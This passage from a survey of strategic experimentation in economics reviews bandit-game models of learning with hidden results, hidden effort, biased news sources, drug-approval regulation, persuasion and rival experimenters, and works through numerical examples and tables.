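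Hudja and Woods (2024), in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*, suspect that people often explore too little even when alone partly because they have mistaken beliefs about exploration. *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation* also finds support for risk aversion as a cause. Kwon's results in *Strategic Experimentation with Uniform Bandit* fit the explanation based on mistaken beliefs. In Kwon's version of the conclusive-breakthrough game, the belief is trivial to calculate, and the typical lone participant behaved almost exactly as predicted.

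Kwon's model also predicts that a group generates no more information than a single player. In *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, Brütt (2025) reports that groups in the experiment generated more. They kept experimenting at beliefs where self-interested players should have stopped, which suggests that a single player's total is not a firm upper limit for real groups, even with conclusive news.

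Brütt's own experiment is the clearest case of a group that experiments more than theory predicts. She had 384 students play in pairs, with a new partner in each of 30 rounds. In each of two stages, both partners chose what share of a small budget to invest in a project that was good with probability 1/2. Only a good project could succeed, and investment made success more likely. Unlike in the standard bandit game, a success paid each partner €13, so partners could free-ride on each other's spending as well as on the information it produced.

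Theory predicts that partners will invest less in the first stage if they can see each other's investments, because a high investment that fails makes the other partner pessimistic and less willing to invest in the second stage. The predicted first-stage investment was 10 per cent of the budget when investments were visible and 34 per cent when they were hidden, but participants invested 71 per cent and 61 per cent. A planner would have had them invest the whole budget in the first stage.

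The participants understood at least part of the problem. They became more pessimistic after a high investment failed, invested less as a result, and expected their partners to do the same. But they did not hold back in the first stage to keep their partners optimistic. Short-sightedness may explain part of the high investment, since someone who ignored the second stage would have invested 81 per cent in the first. But it cannot explain why people invested more when their partners could see their investment. Brütt also found no convincing evidence that people rewarded partners for high investments.

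She suggests instead that people invested to set an example and establish a norm of high effort. Her experiment did not vary norms directly, so the evidence for this explanation is mainly that it fits the data and that the alternatives are weak. The difference between visible and hidden investments is only marginally significant over all 30 rounds, though it is somewhat clearer in the last 15.

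## Hidden results and hidden effort

Brütt compared partners who could see each other's investments with partners who could not. Outside the laboratory, people often see only part of what others do. The results may be hidden, as when a restaurant guest sees which dish the next table orders but not whether it is any good. Or the effort may be hidden, as when a taxpayer hears who got caught using a new tax dodge but not how many people tried it.

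### Results that players can report

In *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs*, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015) let two players see each other's choices but not each other's results. Before each choice, the players can send free, unverifiable messages. Only a good arm can succeed, so if results were public, the players would stop experimenting at the same cutoff as a lone learner.

Honest reporting is easy to sustain. A player who has had a success knows the arm is good and no longer cares what the partner believes. A player without a success could pretend to have had one, but the partner would then use the risky arm forever, so the pretender would learn nothing more from the partner's choices. Any equilibrium with public results therefore has a counterpart with hidden results and honest reports.

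The players can do better still if they report late. In the earlier example of conclusive breakthroughs, a planner would have two players who start at a belief of 1/2 each experiment for 0.55 units of time. If they report nothing during that time, a player who has had no success knows only of their own failures and still has a belief of 0.37 at the end. The players then tell each other, once, whether they have had a success, and stop if neither has.

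A belief of 0.37 is below the myopic cutoff of 1/2, so each player is still tempted to pause and let the other continue. In Heidhues and colleagues' model, a player who pauses loses access to the partner's information. The partner concludes that the player must already have had a success, and from then on uses the risky arm and reports nothing. If the periods between choices are short enough, this deterrent makes the efficient amount of experimentation an equilibrium from any starting belief above the planner's cutoff.

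This interpretation is odd, because a player who knows that the arm is good has no reason to pause. In a 2012 version of their paper, Heidhues and colleagues also try the opposite interpretation, in which a pause means that all the player's earlier experiments failed. The efficient amount of experimentation is still possible, but their construction works only if the players are so optimistic that each would experiment for the current payoff alone until the report is due. In the example with very short periods, this requires a starting belief of at least 3/4.

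### Experimenting to look successful

*Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) removes the messages, so the players can learn about each other's results only from each other's choices. Two players take turns, each choosing once per period. Time has to be discrete, because in continuous time the players could send coded messages by switching arms very rapidly.

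Each use of the risky arm costs c. If the arm is good, each trial pays a prize m with probability λ, which is now a probability per trial instead of a rate. The safe arm pays nothing, and a good risky arm earns an average of g = λm − c per trial. Players discount each period by a factor δ. Suppose λ = 0.2, m = 10, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, so g = 1, and players start with a belief of 1/2 that the arm is good. Each failure multiplies the odds that the arm is good by 0.8.

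At belief p, an experiment has an expected current cost of 1 − 2p. It succeeds with probability 0.2p, and a success secures an average income of 1 per period from the next period on, which is worth 9 today. A lone learner therefore stops when 1 − 2p exceeds 1.8p, that is, at beliefs below 0.263. Starting from a belief of 1/2, the learner reaches this point after five failures, so the lone learner's number of experiments, N*, is 5. If results are public, two players also carry out exactly N* experiments between them before giving up. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning any set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone.

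A planner also counts the partner's gain from a success, which is about 9.5, slightly more than the player's own gain because the partner moves sooner. Counting it lowers the cutoff to 0.176 and raises the efficient number of experiments, N**, to 7.

When results are hidden, a player who keeps using the risky arm may have had a success or may still be experimenting. The partner has to allow for both, and so is at least as optimistic as someone who had seen every failure. Renault and colleagues prove that the players therefore carry out at least N* experiments in every Nash equilibrium. They also prove that the players cannot keep each other experimenting forever on a bad arm. If one player were going to continue whatever happened, the choice to continue would carry no information, and the partner's own failures would eventually lead the partner to stop.

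In a simple Nash equilibrium of the example, the players run ten experiments in total. Each player experiments five times, as if alone, and then continues only after a success, which reveals the outcome to the other. A player who stops early learns nothing more, because the partner then uses the risky arm forever.

This threat again depends on the partner reading a pause as a sign of success. Renault and colleagues rule out that reading. In what they call a *reasonable* equilibrium, a player who chooses the safe arm reveals that all their experiments so far have failed, and the partner learns nothing new if that player returns to the risky arm straight afterwards. Renault and colleagues also object that, in the equilibria of Heidhues and colleagues, a player who has heard a claim of success keeps believing it even if the claimant returns to the safe arm.

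### The encouragement cutoff

A player can still mislead a partner in a reasonable equilibrium. Suppose Ann has run what should be the last experiment, without success, and Ben has then chosen the safe arm. If Ann uses the risky arm once more, Ben concludes that she has had a success, because he expected her to stop otherwise, so he uses the risky arm too. Ann then returns to the safe arm, which reveals that she had no success. Ben continues only if his own trial succeeded, so Ann learns the results of two experiments by running just one more herself.

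The *encouragement cutoff* p̂ is the belief at which this is just worthwhile:

c − p̂λm = [δ/(1 − δ)]·p̂·[λ + δ(1 − λ)λ]·g.

The left-hand side is the expected current cost of Ann's experiment. On the right, λ is her own chance of success on a good arm. The other term in the bracket is the chance that only Ben succeeds, discounted by a further period because she must wait to see him continue. In the example, p̂ is 0.196. At that belief the experiment costs 0.61, and Ann's own chance of success is worth only 0.35. The chance that only Ben succeeds adds 0.25, which covers the rest.

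Renault and colleagues prove that in a reasonable equilibrium, nobody experiments at a belief below p̂. In a *pure* equilibrium, where players do not randomise, they also keep experimenting until the evidence from all their failures has brought the belief down to p̂. Otherwise, one of them could gain by Ann's trick.

The encouragement cutoff is always above the planner's, by less than two failures' worth of evidence. If the starting belief is above the lone learner's cutoff and the arm is bad, the number of experiments in a pure reasonable equilibrium is therefore between N** − 2 and 2N**. The upper limit is 2N** because each player may have to reach p̂ through their own failures alone. The 2025 version by Renault and colleagues put the lower limit at N**.

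In the example, it takes seven failures to bring the belief from 1/2 to below p̂, so the group carries out at least seven experiments and at most fourteen. The most direct way to reach fourteen, with each player experimenting whenever their own belief is above p̂, is not an equilibrium here. The player due to run the fourteenth experiment is about to learn the results of the other's seven without having to experiment. One more experiment would be worthwhile only if the player's belief were at least 0.42, and after six failures of their own it is only 0.21.

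Other numbers do allow such an equilibrium, and Renault and colleagues show that the total can get arbitrarily close to 2N**. Their proof uses starting beliefs close to 1, which make the players so optimistic that N** is large and each is willing to run many experiments for the current payoff.

Pure reasonable equilibria do not always exist. In the example, none exists for starting beliefs between 0.23 and 0.29, and very patient players face the same problem unless a good arm succeeds almost every time. Players then have to randomise, and in one such equilibrium they may stop after a single experiment even though a planner would continue. The finding that hidden results prevent serious under-experimentation therefore applies only to pure equilibria. With randomisation, the general guarantee is the lone learner's N*.

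### Hidden effort when successes are public

In *Collaborating*, Bonatti and Hörner (2011) instead study a team whose members all know whether their common project has succeeded, but not how hard the others have worked. The project may not be feasible. Members shirk and procrastinate. Until the project succeeds, their effort dwindles but never stops. Larger teams take longer to succeed. Deadlines reduce the problem, but better monitoring may not.

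Monitoring can backfire because of the direction of the news. If a member visibly works hard without success, the others grow more pessimistic and do less. Hidden effort does not discourage them because they do not see it.

The procrastination appears to come from the shared benefits of success, not from secrecy. In *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, Bonatti and Hörner (2016) consider hidden effort in the game of Keller and colleagues, where players share information but not payoffs. In the only symmetric equilibrium, everyone experiments full-time until the belief reaches the cutoff at which a lone learner would stop. A player who is going to experiment should do so early, because the others' failures will make the risky arm look worse later.

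In the earlier example, five players therefore do as well as in the best equilibrium with punishment, without needing threats. At a belief of 0.40, each player gains about three times as much over the safe arm as in the symmetric Markov equilibrium with visible effort. The total amount of experimentation is still the same as a lone learner's, far less than the planner would choose.

### Hidden effort when failures are public

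*Learning to Disagree* is mainly about conclusive breakdowns. The players all learn when a machine fails but can't see who else is using one. Bonatti and Hörner find that the players choose their starting times at random, and that they come to hold different beliefs even though they start with the same one and hear the same news.

When effort is hidden, players cannot keep dividing their time between the machines as they do when effort is visible. Suppose a player was indifferent between the machines and used the risky one slightly more than planned. If nothing failed, the player would become more optimistic and want to use it even more. Each player therefore uses only the safe machine until some moment, then only the risky one.

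The players cannot all start at known times either. With two players, Ann prefers to wait and let Ben test the machine if he will start soon, but she prefers to start at once if he will start much later. No pair of fixed dates suits them both, so each has to start at a time the other cannot predict.

In the earlier example of conclusive breakdowns, five players all start at once if their belief is above 0.455, and nobody ever starts if it is below 1/3. With visible effort, the symmetric group would start at beliefs as low as 0.258, so hidden effort removes the encouragement effect. At a starting belief of 0.40, Bonatti and Hörner's formulas give each player an 8 per cent chance of starting immediately and a 13 per cent chance of starting at a random moment in the next 0.47 units of time. Otherwise, the player waits until the end of that period.

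If nothing has failed by then, a player who has waited has a belief of 0.455. One who started immediately has a belief of 0.571, because the lack of failures on that player's own machine is additional evidence. Neither knows the other's belief, because neither knows when the other started.

The table shows each of the five players' expected saving relative to the safe machine. The visible-effort column is for the symmetric Markov equilibrium.

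| Belief | Lone learner | Hidden effort | Visible effort | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.183 |
| 0.35 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.203 | 0.242 |
| 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.289 | 0.300 |
| 0.45 | 0.175 | 0.350 | 0.358 | 0.358 |

Bonatti and Hörner prove that, with bad news of this kind, players are better off if they can see each other's effort. A player who visibly uses the risky machine without a failure makes the others more optimistic, so they join in, which cannot happen when use is hidden. Additional players do not help either. In the range where players randomise, each newcomer makes the others wait longer, and everyone's expected saving stays the same.

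The differences in timing themselves leave the players worse off. With two players, a mediator can reduce their losses by privately telling each one when to start, which brings the two dates slightly closer together. Bonatti and Hörner also report a stronger remedy, in which the players partly compensate anyone who suffers a breakdown. If they set the compensation correctly, it restores the efficient outcome whether or not effort is visible.

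### A leader who knows more

In Dong (2018), *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information*, both effort and results are public, but one of two players sees a private signal about the risky arm before the game starts. Dong's examples include an experienced farmer who tries a new fertiliser alongside a novice. News again comes as conclusive breakthroughs. The informed player, or leader, is an optimist after a good signal and a pessimist after a bad one. The uninformed player, or follower, can try to infer the signal from the leader's effort.

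Suppose the starting belief is 1/2 and the signal is right 80 per cent of the time. An optimistic leader has a belief of 0.8 and a pessimistic leader has a belief of 0.2. If a bad signal were public, both players in the earlier example would stop immediately, since 0.2 is below the lone learner's cutoff of 1/3.

Dong constructs an equilibrium in which an optimistic leader works full-time and a pessimistic one does the same for a random length of time. The longer the leader persists, the more confident the follower becomes that the signal was good, so she can become more optimistic even as the experiments fail. In the example, her belief is about 0.61 if the failures alone would have halved the odds from their starting value but the leader's persistence has raised the probability of a good signal from 0.5 to 0.9.

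The follower's effort must also rise over time. As failures accumulate, the pessimistic leader has less and less reason to continue, and will keep imitating an optimistic leader only if the follower helps more. Dong calls this *mutual encouragement*. In the standard game with conclusive breakthroughs, effort never rises while the experiments fail.

The equilibrium exists only if the signal is precise enough and pessimistic leaders are not too rare. If the signal is precise enough, hiding it from the follower also raises the players' total payoff. An optimistic leader loses little because she is already fairly sure of the answer, while a pessimistic leader and the follower both gain from the extra experimentation.

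### More experimentation, but not always a higher payoff

Secrecy tends to encourage experimentation when it hides bad news. If one player's failures or bad signal are hidden, the other player stays optimistic enough to continue. When news arrives as breakthroughs, hiding effort prevents one player's fruitless work from discouraging the rest, although in the game without shared payoffs the group experiments faster but no more in total. When news arrives as breakdowns, hiding effort discourages experimentation because it conceals the good news that someone has been using the machine without trouble.

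A larger total can still leave the players worse off. The table uses the earlier example with a prize of 10. The players start at a belief of 1/2 and experiment without a break. Each player would gain an average of 1 per period if they knew from the start that the arm was good.

| Failed experiments before the players stop | Chance of abandoning a good arm | Average gain per player |
|---|---|---|
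| 5, with public results | 33% | 0.258 |
| 7, as the planner would choose | 21% | 0.273 |
| 10, if each player first experiments as if alone | 11% | 0.260 |
| 14, the upper limit with hidden results | 4% | 0.227 |

The players are hardly better off with ten hidden experiments than with five public ones, even though they abandon a good arm only a third as often. Fourteen hidden experiments would almost eliminate that mistake, but the players would be worse off than with five public ones because they would spend too long experimenting with an arm that is probably bad.

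## Experiments that lean one way, and experimenters who want one answer

In the games with hidden results, all the players gained from finding out whether the risky arm was good. A company that tests its own drug, however, wants approval whether or not the drug works. People may distrust its trial because the company gains from one conclusion, or because the experiment leans one way, like a safety trial that can expose a harmful drug but can never quite prove that a drug is harmless. These problems can occur separately, since a disinterested doctor can run an experiment that leans and a company with a stake in the result can run one that doesn't.

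### Choosing between sources that lean

*Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018) studies a single learner who must choose one of two actions and can first divide attention between two news sources. Its examples include jurors, scientists and voters. Suppose instead that a doctor must adopt or reject a drug, which is either good or bad. A *favourable source* nearly always reports in the drug's favour, but if the drug is bad, the source produces proof that it is bad at rate λ. An *unfavourable source* nearly always reports against the drug, but if the drug is good, the source produces proof that it is good at the same rate.

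The proofs are conclusive breakdowns and breakthroughs, so while none arrives, the favourable source makes the doctor more optimistic and the unfavourable source makes her less so. If she gives a share a of her attention to the unfavourable source and the rest to the favourable one, her belief p that the drug is good changes at the rate

−λ(2a − 1)p(1 − p).

Equal attention leaves the belief where it is until proof arrives.

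Unlike a player in a bandit game, the doctor earns nothing while she learns, and her decision is final. Suppose that a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs 1, λ is 1, attention costs 0.2 per unit of time, and there is no discounting. Che and Mierendorff's results then give the following policy:

| Belief | What the doctor does | Belief while no proof arrives |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | rejects the drug | – |
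| 0.10 to 0.215 | unfavourable source | falls to 0.10 |
| 0.215 to 0.50 | favourable source | rises to 0.50 |
| 0.50 | both sources equally | stays at 0.50 |
| 0.50 to 0.785 | unfavourable source | falls to 0.50 |
| 0.785 to 0.90 | favourable source | rises to 0.90 |
| above 0.90 | adopts the drug | – |

The outer bounds are the beliefs at which the expected benefit of attention equals its cost. At a belief of 0.90, the favourable source exposes a bad drug at an expected rate of 0.1, and each discovery turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1. The expected benefit is therefore 0.2 per unit of time, which equals the cost of attention. In general, without discounting, the doctor rejects at beliefs below c/(λG) and adopts at beliefs above 1 − c/(λB), where c is the cost of attention, G is the loss from rejecting a good drug instead of adopting it, and B is the loss from adopting a bad drug instead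 of rejecting it.

Near these bounds, the doctor uses the source that leans the same way she does, because it lets her decide quickly. At 0.85, the favourable source takes an average of 0.45 units of time and leads to a mistake 9 per cent of the time. If she started with the unfavourable source and never decided without proof, she would make no mistakes but would need 1.56 units. Avoiding the mistakes would raise her payoff by 0.19, but the extra time would lower it by 0.22.

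With a moderate belief, she has more to learn, and the quick method takes longer. At a belief of 0.60, the favourable source takes 1.41 units of time on average and leads to a mistake in 7 per cent of cases, while the opposite source takes 1.96 units. Avoiding the mistakes now raises her payoff by 0.13 and the extra time lowers it by only 0.11, so she chooses the opposite source.

The choice also depends on the cost of attention. If attention cost 1 or more per unit of time, the doctor would decide immediately, whatever her belief. If it cost between about 0.24 and 1, she would use only the source that shares her leaning. She would use the opposite source only if attention cost less than about 0.24.

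A small difference in starting beliefs can therefore lead to very different results. A doctor who starts with a belief of 0.78 never makes a mistake and takes 1.7 units of time on average, while one who starts at 0.79 takes 0.8 units and is wrong in 9 per cent of cases. With Brownian news and fixed stopping bounds, by contrast, a decision's accuracy depends only on the bound at which the learner stops.

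### What a known lean changes

A source that nearly always reports in a drug's favour does not make a doctor too optimistic if she knows about the lean, because she then gives little weight to each favourable report and a great deal to a rare unfavourable one. The table compares three plans for a doctor who starts with a belief of 0.60.

| | Favourable source only, up to 0.90 | Unfavourable source only, down to 0.10 | Unfavourable source down to 0.50, then both |
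|---|---|---|---|
| Possible final beliefs | 0.90 or 0 | 1 or 0.10 | 1 or 0 |
| Chance of the higher one | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| Average final belief | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance of adopting a bad drug | 6.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of rejecting a good drug | 0 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Average time | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.96 |

All three plans leave the average belief at 0.60, as the martingale property requires. A plan's lean affects how long the doctor learns and which mistake she may make. With the favourable source alone, she may adopt a bad drug but never rejects a good one. The reverse holds with the unfavourable source alone.

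Che and Mierendorff apply the model to voters who choose between left-wing and right-wing news. Voters with fairly extreme beliefs follow outlets that share their views, and their beliefs usually grow more extreme, as in an "echo chamber". If news is informative enough for its cost, moderates follow the opposite outlets. A moderately right-wing voter hopes to find strong evidence for the right, and such evidence is most convincing in a left-wing outlet, which reports it only if it meets a very high standard. Che and Mierendorff cite a study by Chiang and Knight in which a newspaper's endorsement of a presidential candidate influenced readers only if it went against the paper's leaning. This suggests that readers allow for a known lean, at least to some extent.

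A deadline makes the source that shares the learner's leaning more attractive. If the doctor has time for only one look, she will probably find no proof and will have to decide without it. If she looks at the favourable source, she adopts the drug unless she sees proof against it, which is the better default if the drug is probably good. Che and Mierendorff therefore conjecture that people turn increasingly to like-minded sources as a decision approaches. They point to survey evidence of this pattern before the 2004 American presidential election.

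### A company that wants approval

The doctor pays for her own research and suffers from her own mistakes. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) divides these roles between a company and an approver. The company pays for the research and gains from approval whether the drug is good or bad. The approver, who represents patients or their doctors, gains if an approved drug is good and loses if it is bad. The research produces Brownian news, so the evidence does not lean toward good or bad news, and both sides see all of it. Both get nothing if the drug is rejected.

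As in Wald's problem, research continues while the belief is between two bounds. The company abandons the drug at the lower bound and receives approval at the upper one. Suppose that approval gains the company 2, and that the approver gains 4 from a good drug and loses 6 from a bad one. Research costs 2 per unit of time, the discount rate is 1, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10, and the starting belief is 0.50. The model then gives these results:

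| Who is in control | Lower bound | Upper bound | Share of bad drugs approved | Share of good drugs abandoned | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.102 | 0.732 | 34% | 7% | 1.51 |
| Company | 0.108 | 0.600 | 64% | 4% | 1.37 |
| Approver who commits to a standard | 0.217 | 0.856 | 13% | 24% | 1.31 |
| Approver who cannot commit | 0.263 | 0.905 | 7% | 33% | 1.11 |

When the company is in control, it can ask for approval only once, and the approver's decision to accept or reject the drug is final. The approver accepts if the belief is at least 0.60, the point at which the expected gain from a good drug equals the expected loss from a bad one. The company therefore stops its research as soon as the belief reaches 0.60. It takes the entire joint gain of 1.37, while the approver gains nothing on average.

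If the approver can ask for more evidence, she sets a much higher standard, because she doesn't pay for the research and loses only from the delay. This makes approval less likely and more expensive to reach, so the company gives up at a higher belief. When the approver is in control and can't commit, the company gains 0.24 and the approver gains 0.87.

The approver can do better by announcing a standard in advance and keeping to it. She then chooses a more lenient one, 0.856 instead of 0.905, to persuade the company to continue longer when the news is bad. Both sides' gains rise, to 0.39 and 0.92. Henry and Ottaviani report that McClellan (2017) found an even better rule for the approver, which keeps the standard fixed until the company is about to give up and then lowers it gradually, though never below the belief at which approval is worth nothing to her.

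The planner counts the cost of research as well as both sides' gains and losses. Henry and Ottaviani prove that, whenever research is costly, the lower bound is higher under every other arrangement than under the planner. They describe this as an excess of false rejections, because the lower bound is the probability that an abandoned drug is good. The share of good drugs that are abandoned is a different measure, and it can be lower than under the planner. In the example, it is 4 per cent when the company is in control and 7 per cent under the planner, because the company needs less good news to reach its upper bound.

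The company's upper bound may be too low or too high. In the example, it is too low, and nearly two-thirds of bad drugs win approval. If research cost 10 per unit of time instead of 2, the planner would approve at 0.538, so the company's bound of 0.600 would already be too high. At that cost, an approver who could commit to a standard would set it at 0.718. Without commitment, the approver would demand 0.848, and the company would not begin research at a belief of 0.50.

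If research is free and nobody discounts, an approver who sets the standard demands certainty, as the planner would. But Henry and Ottaviani prove that the joint gain is higher with the company in control once the cost of research exceeds some level, which can be zero if the two sides are impatient enough. The joint gain counts a dollar of profit the same as a dollar's worth of health, which weakens the case for company control. In the example, company control raises the joint gain slightly above what an approver who commits would achieve, but the whole joint gain goes to the company, while patients bear the losses from bad drugs and end up no better off than if there were no drug.

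A higher fixed price, which patients pay to the company, makes patients more reluctant to accept the drug. This raises the upper bound when the company is in control. The higher price also gives the company more reason to do research. Henry and Ottaviani show that company control has the higher joint gain if the price is above a certain level. If the company could set the price when it asked for approval, it could take the whole joint gain and would do the same research as the planner. If the approver could set the price at that point, she would leave the company nothing, so the company would do no research.

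Henry and Ottaviani relate the three arrangements to the history of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, companies decided when to market a drug, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. After a 1938 law, the Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to demand more evidence, and amendments in 1962 allowed it to set standards in advance. An agency that also counts the cost of trials may want to commit to a stricter standard than it would apply without commitment. If the drug's price is high, companies will test unpromising drugs too much, and a strict standard discourages such testing.

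### A listener who can walk away

The approver in Henry and Ottaviani's model sees the company's results at no cost and can keep it working by withholding approval. A salesperson has less control over a customer, who has to spend time listening and may leave. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2020) study this situation in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*. A sender wants a receiver to take a particular action, but the receiver wants to take it only if the state is good. At each moment, the sender chooses an experiment, and both incur a cost while it runs. The receiver sees the result, then either keeps listening or makes a final decision.

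The sender chooses the lean of each experiment and how conclusive it is. News that would move the belief from p to a target q arrives at the rate

λp(1 − p)/|q − p|,

so a small jump comes sooner than a large one. The news is good if q is above p and bad if q is below it.

The benchmark is a model by Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in which evidence is free and immediate and the sender can commit to any experiment. Suppose the sender is a seller and the receiver is a buyer with the same payoffs as the approver, so he buys if his belief is at least 0.60. The starting belief is 0.50. The seller's best experiment moves the belief to either 0 or exactly 0.60. The average belief must stay at 0.50, so the buyer reaches 0.60 and buys with probability 5/6, and he gains nothing on average. Henry and Ottaviani's company achieves the same result in the limit where research is free and there is no discounting,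 even though it can only choose when to stop an even-handed experiment.

A buyer who has to pay to listen won't do so if he expects to gain nothing. Che and colleagues show that this can prevent any persuasion. If the seller expects the buyer to leave at any moment, she chooses the news most likely to produce an immediate sale, which raises his belief to 0.60 and arrives at a rate of 2.5λ. But buying at that belief is worth nothing to him, so he is right to leave. News that raised his belief to 0.90 would be worth 3 to him, but it would arrive at only a quarter of the rate, and the seller has no reason to try for it if she thinks he is leaving.

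Persuasion can succeed if the buyer expects the seller to provide enough information in future. If she then pauses, he waits for her to resume, so the pause gains her nothing. Che and colleagues prove that, as the cost of experiments approaches zero, such expectations can support a wide range of equilibria. In the example, the seller's best equilibrium approaches a 5/6 chance of a sale and no gain for the buyer. In the buyer's best equilibrium, he learns the state almost for certain, buys with a probability of about 1/2 and gains about 2. Every outcome between these is also possible in the limit. The equilibrium without persuasion still exists, so low costs do not guarantee persuasion.

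These equilibria are all Markov perfect, so they do not rely on punishment for past behaviour. The buyer's expectations about the future are enough to keep the seller honest about her effort.

The seller changes the lean of her experiments as the belief changes. When the buyer is almost persuaded, she looks for conclusive bad news. Such news would hurt her case, but it is unlikely to arrive, and the buyer grows more confident as time passes without it. Che and colleagues call this *confidence-building* and compare it to overselling. When the buyer is very doubtful, confidence-building would take too long, so the seller looks for good news that would make the belief jump, even though the buyer's confidence falls until it arrives. She may also combine the two kinds of experiment so that the belief stays constant until decisive news arrives.

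### Approving the design of a trial

Drug companies submit the design of a trial before it begins. Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026), in *Designing persuasive experiments*, propose that regulators use this stage to limit the company's influence on the evidence. The regulator would announce a minimum expected welfare and accept any design that meets it, and the company would choose the one it prefers. A design's expected welfare is the average value of the regulator's best decision at each belief where the trial might end, weighted by the probability of ending there.

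If evidence were free and the approver's payoffs were those in the earlier example, a company facing no minimum on expected welfare would choose the design that ends at a belief of 0 or 0.60. The regulator would approve all good drugs and two-thirds of bad ones, and expected welfare would be zero. If the regulator required an expected welfare of at least 1, the company would have to replace 0.60 with 0.75. All good drugs would still be approved, but only one-third of bad ones would be. The highest expected welfare that any design could achieve is 2, from a trial that reveals the state for certain.

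The regulator does not need to know what a trial costs the company or how much the company would gain from approval. This is useful because companies can misstate both, and because the law often requires regulators to treat all applicants alike. Adusumilli and Vemulapati suggest setting the minimum at the expected welfare of a conventional randomised trial.

They also derive the company's best design when the effects of two treatments can take any value and prior beliefs about them are normally distributed. The company and the regulator then agree on how to divide patients between the treatments, because both want the most precise estimate for the money, but they may disagree about when to stop the trial. If approval brings the company the same benefit however well the drug works, its best design requires less evidence for approval than for rejection. In a numerical study based on past clinical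 trials, such designs needed over 48 per cent fewer patients on average than conventional trials with the same expected welfare, which would save a company nearly $6 million.

The proposal assumes that the company can fully commit to its design, including its stopping rule. In Che and colleagues' model, by contrast, the sender cannot commit to any future experiments. If a company could stop early after a run of good results, or continue past the planned end after a run of bad ones, the trial's expected welfare would no longer be what the regulator approved. The regulator and the company must also agree on a starting belief. If that belief is too optimistic, a weak design can appear to meet the minimum.

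## Rivals: opposed interests, races and prizes

A company that tests its own drug has a stake in the result, but so far it has had no competitors. A rival can change how much a player experiments, for instance by making the player hurry to succeed first. If one player's success also harms the other, rivalry changes the efficient amount of experimentation too, because a planner has to count that harm.

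In the earlier example of conclusive breakthroughs, a success is worth 4 on the per-unit scale to the player who has it, made up of a prize of 2 now and 2 per unit of time afterwards. It is worth 2 to a second player, who learns that the arm is good. A planner with two players therefore stops at a belief of 1/4. If the success instead leaves the second player with nothing, as when a patent drives a competitor out of business, the pair's total after a success falls from 6 to 4, and the planner stops at 1/2. In both cases, a player whose rival has stopped would continue alone until the belief falls to 1/3, which is too little experimentation in the first case and too much in the second.

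### One good arm between two players

Klein and Rady (2010), in *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, study two players who each have a risky arm, exactly one of which is good. Their interests do not clash directly. For example, one drug company may believe a virus causes a disease while another believes a bacterium does. News comes as conclusive breakthroughs, and both players see all choices and results.

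Let p be the probability that Ann's risky arm is the good one, so that Ben's is good with probability 1 − p. While nobody succeeds, the belief changes at the rate

−(k₁ − k₂)λp(1 − p),

where k₁ and k₂ are 1 if Ann and Ben respectively experiment and 0 if they do not. If Ann experiments alone from a belief of 1/2 and has no success for one unit of time, p falls to 0.27 and Ben's confidence in his own arm rises to 0.73. Her failures encourage him. If both experiment, their failures cancel out and the belief stays where it is until one of them succeeds.

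When the players' arms have opposite quality, both can use simple cutoffs, which is impossible when the arms have the same quality. In the same-quality game, Ben starts to experiment as the belief rises, and Ann gives up her cutoff because she prefers to watch him. With opposite arms, Ben becomes less willing to experiment as Ann becomes more optimistic. At higher beliefs she has less to lose by experimenting and no more to learn from him, so if she experiments at one belief, she also does so at every higher one.

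Ann's cutoff depends on what Ben is doing when she reaches it. If he is on the safe arm, she is effectively learning alone and uses the single-agent cutoff. If he is experimenting, she uses the myopic cutoff. When both experiment, a success arrives at rate λ whichever arm is good, and it reveals which one is. Ann's expected payoff is then linear in the belief, so the information from her own experiment has no value to her, and she experiments only if her immediate expected payoff is higher than on the safe arm.

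The outcome depends on the stakes. In an earlier version of the paper, Klein and Rady (2008) measure the stakes by g/s, the average payoff of a good risky arm divided by that of the safe arm. The table applies their formulas to the case r = λ = s = 1.

| | g = 1.4 | g = 1.75 | g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent cutoff | 0.556 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
| Myopic cutoff | 0.714 | 0.571 | 0.400 |
| Planner has both experiment | never | from 0.444 to 0.556 | from 0.333 to 0.667 |
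| Both experiment in equilibrium | never | only at a single belief | from 0.400 to 0.600 |
| Nobody experiments | from 0.444 to 0.556 | never | never |

In the middle column, Ann and Ben can swap roles at any belief between 0.429 and 0.571. The 2008 version states that every equilibrium uses cutoffs, but the 2010 version adds equilibria, for intermediate stakes, in which the players swap roles several times. In these equilibria, payoffs jump at some beliefs because two almost identical starting beliefs can lead to very different sequences of experiments.

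The players are certain to find the good arm if

g/s ≥ (2r + λ)/(r + λ).

This is the condition for the single-agent cutoff to be at most 1/2. Ann's and Ben's beliefs in their own arms add up to 1, so at least one of them always has a belief of 1/2 or more. If the condition holds, that player is willing to experiment, so learning never stops. With r = λ, the stakes must be at least 1.5. Very patient players need stakes only slightly above 1, and very impatient ones need almost 2.

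In the earlier example, where g/s is 2, two players with arms of the same quality who start with a belief of 1/2 miss a good arm half the time. With opposite arms, they always find the good one. They may still take longer than a planner would, since each free-rides at some beliefs, but the loss can be small. With g = 2.5 and a belief of 0.35, their expected payoffs average 1.489, compared with 1.5 under a planner.

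If the stakes are too low to meet the condition, learning can stop, but only where a planner would stop it. In the first column, Ann's failures lower the belief to her cutoff of 0.556, but Ben would not start until it fell to 0.444, so nothing she does can bring him in. This depends on the direction of the news. The 2008 version points out that if Ann's arm could also produce bad news, a single large drop in the belief might make Ben's experiments worthwhile, and a planner might then want her to continue for his sake.

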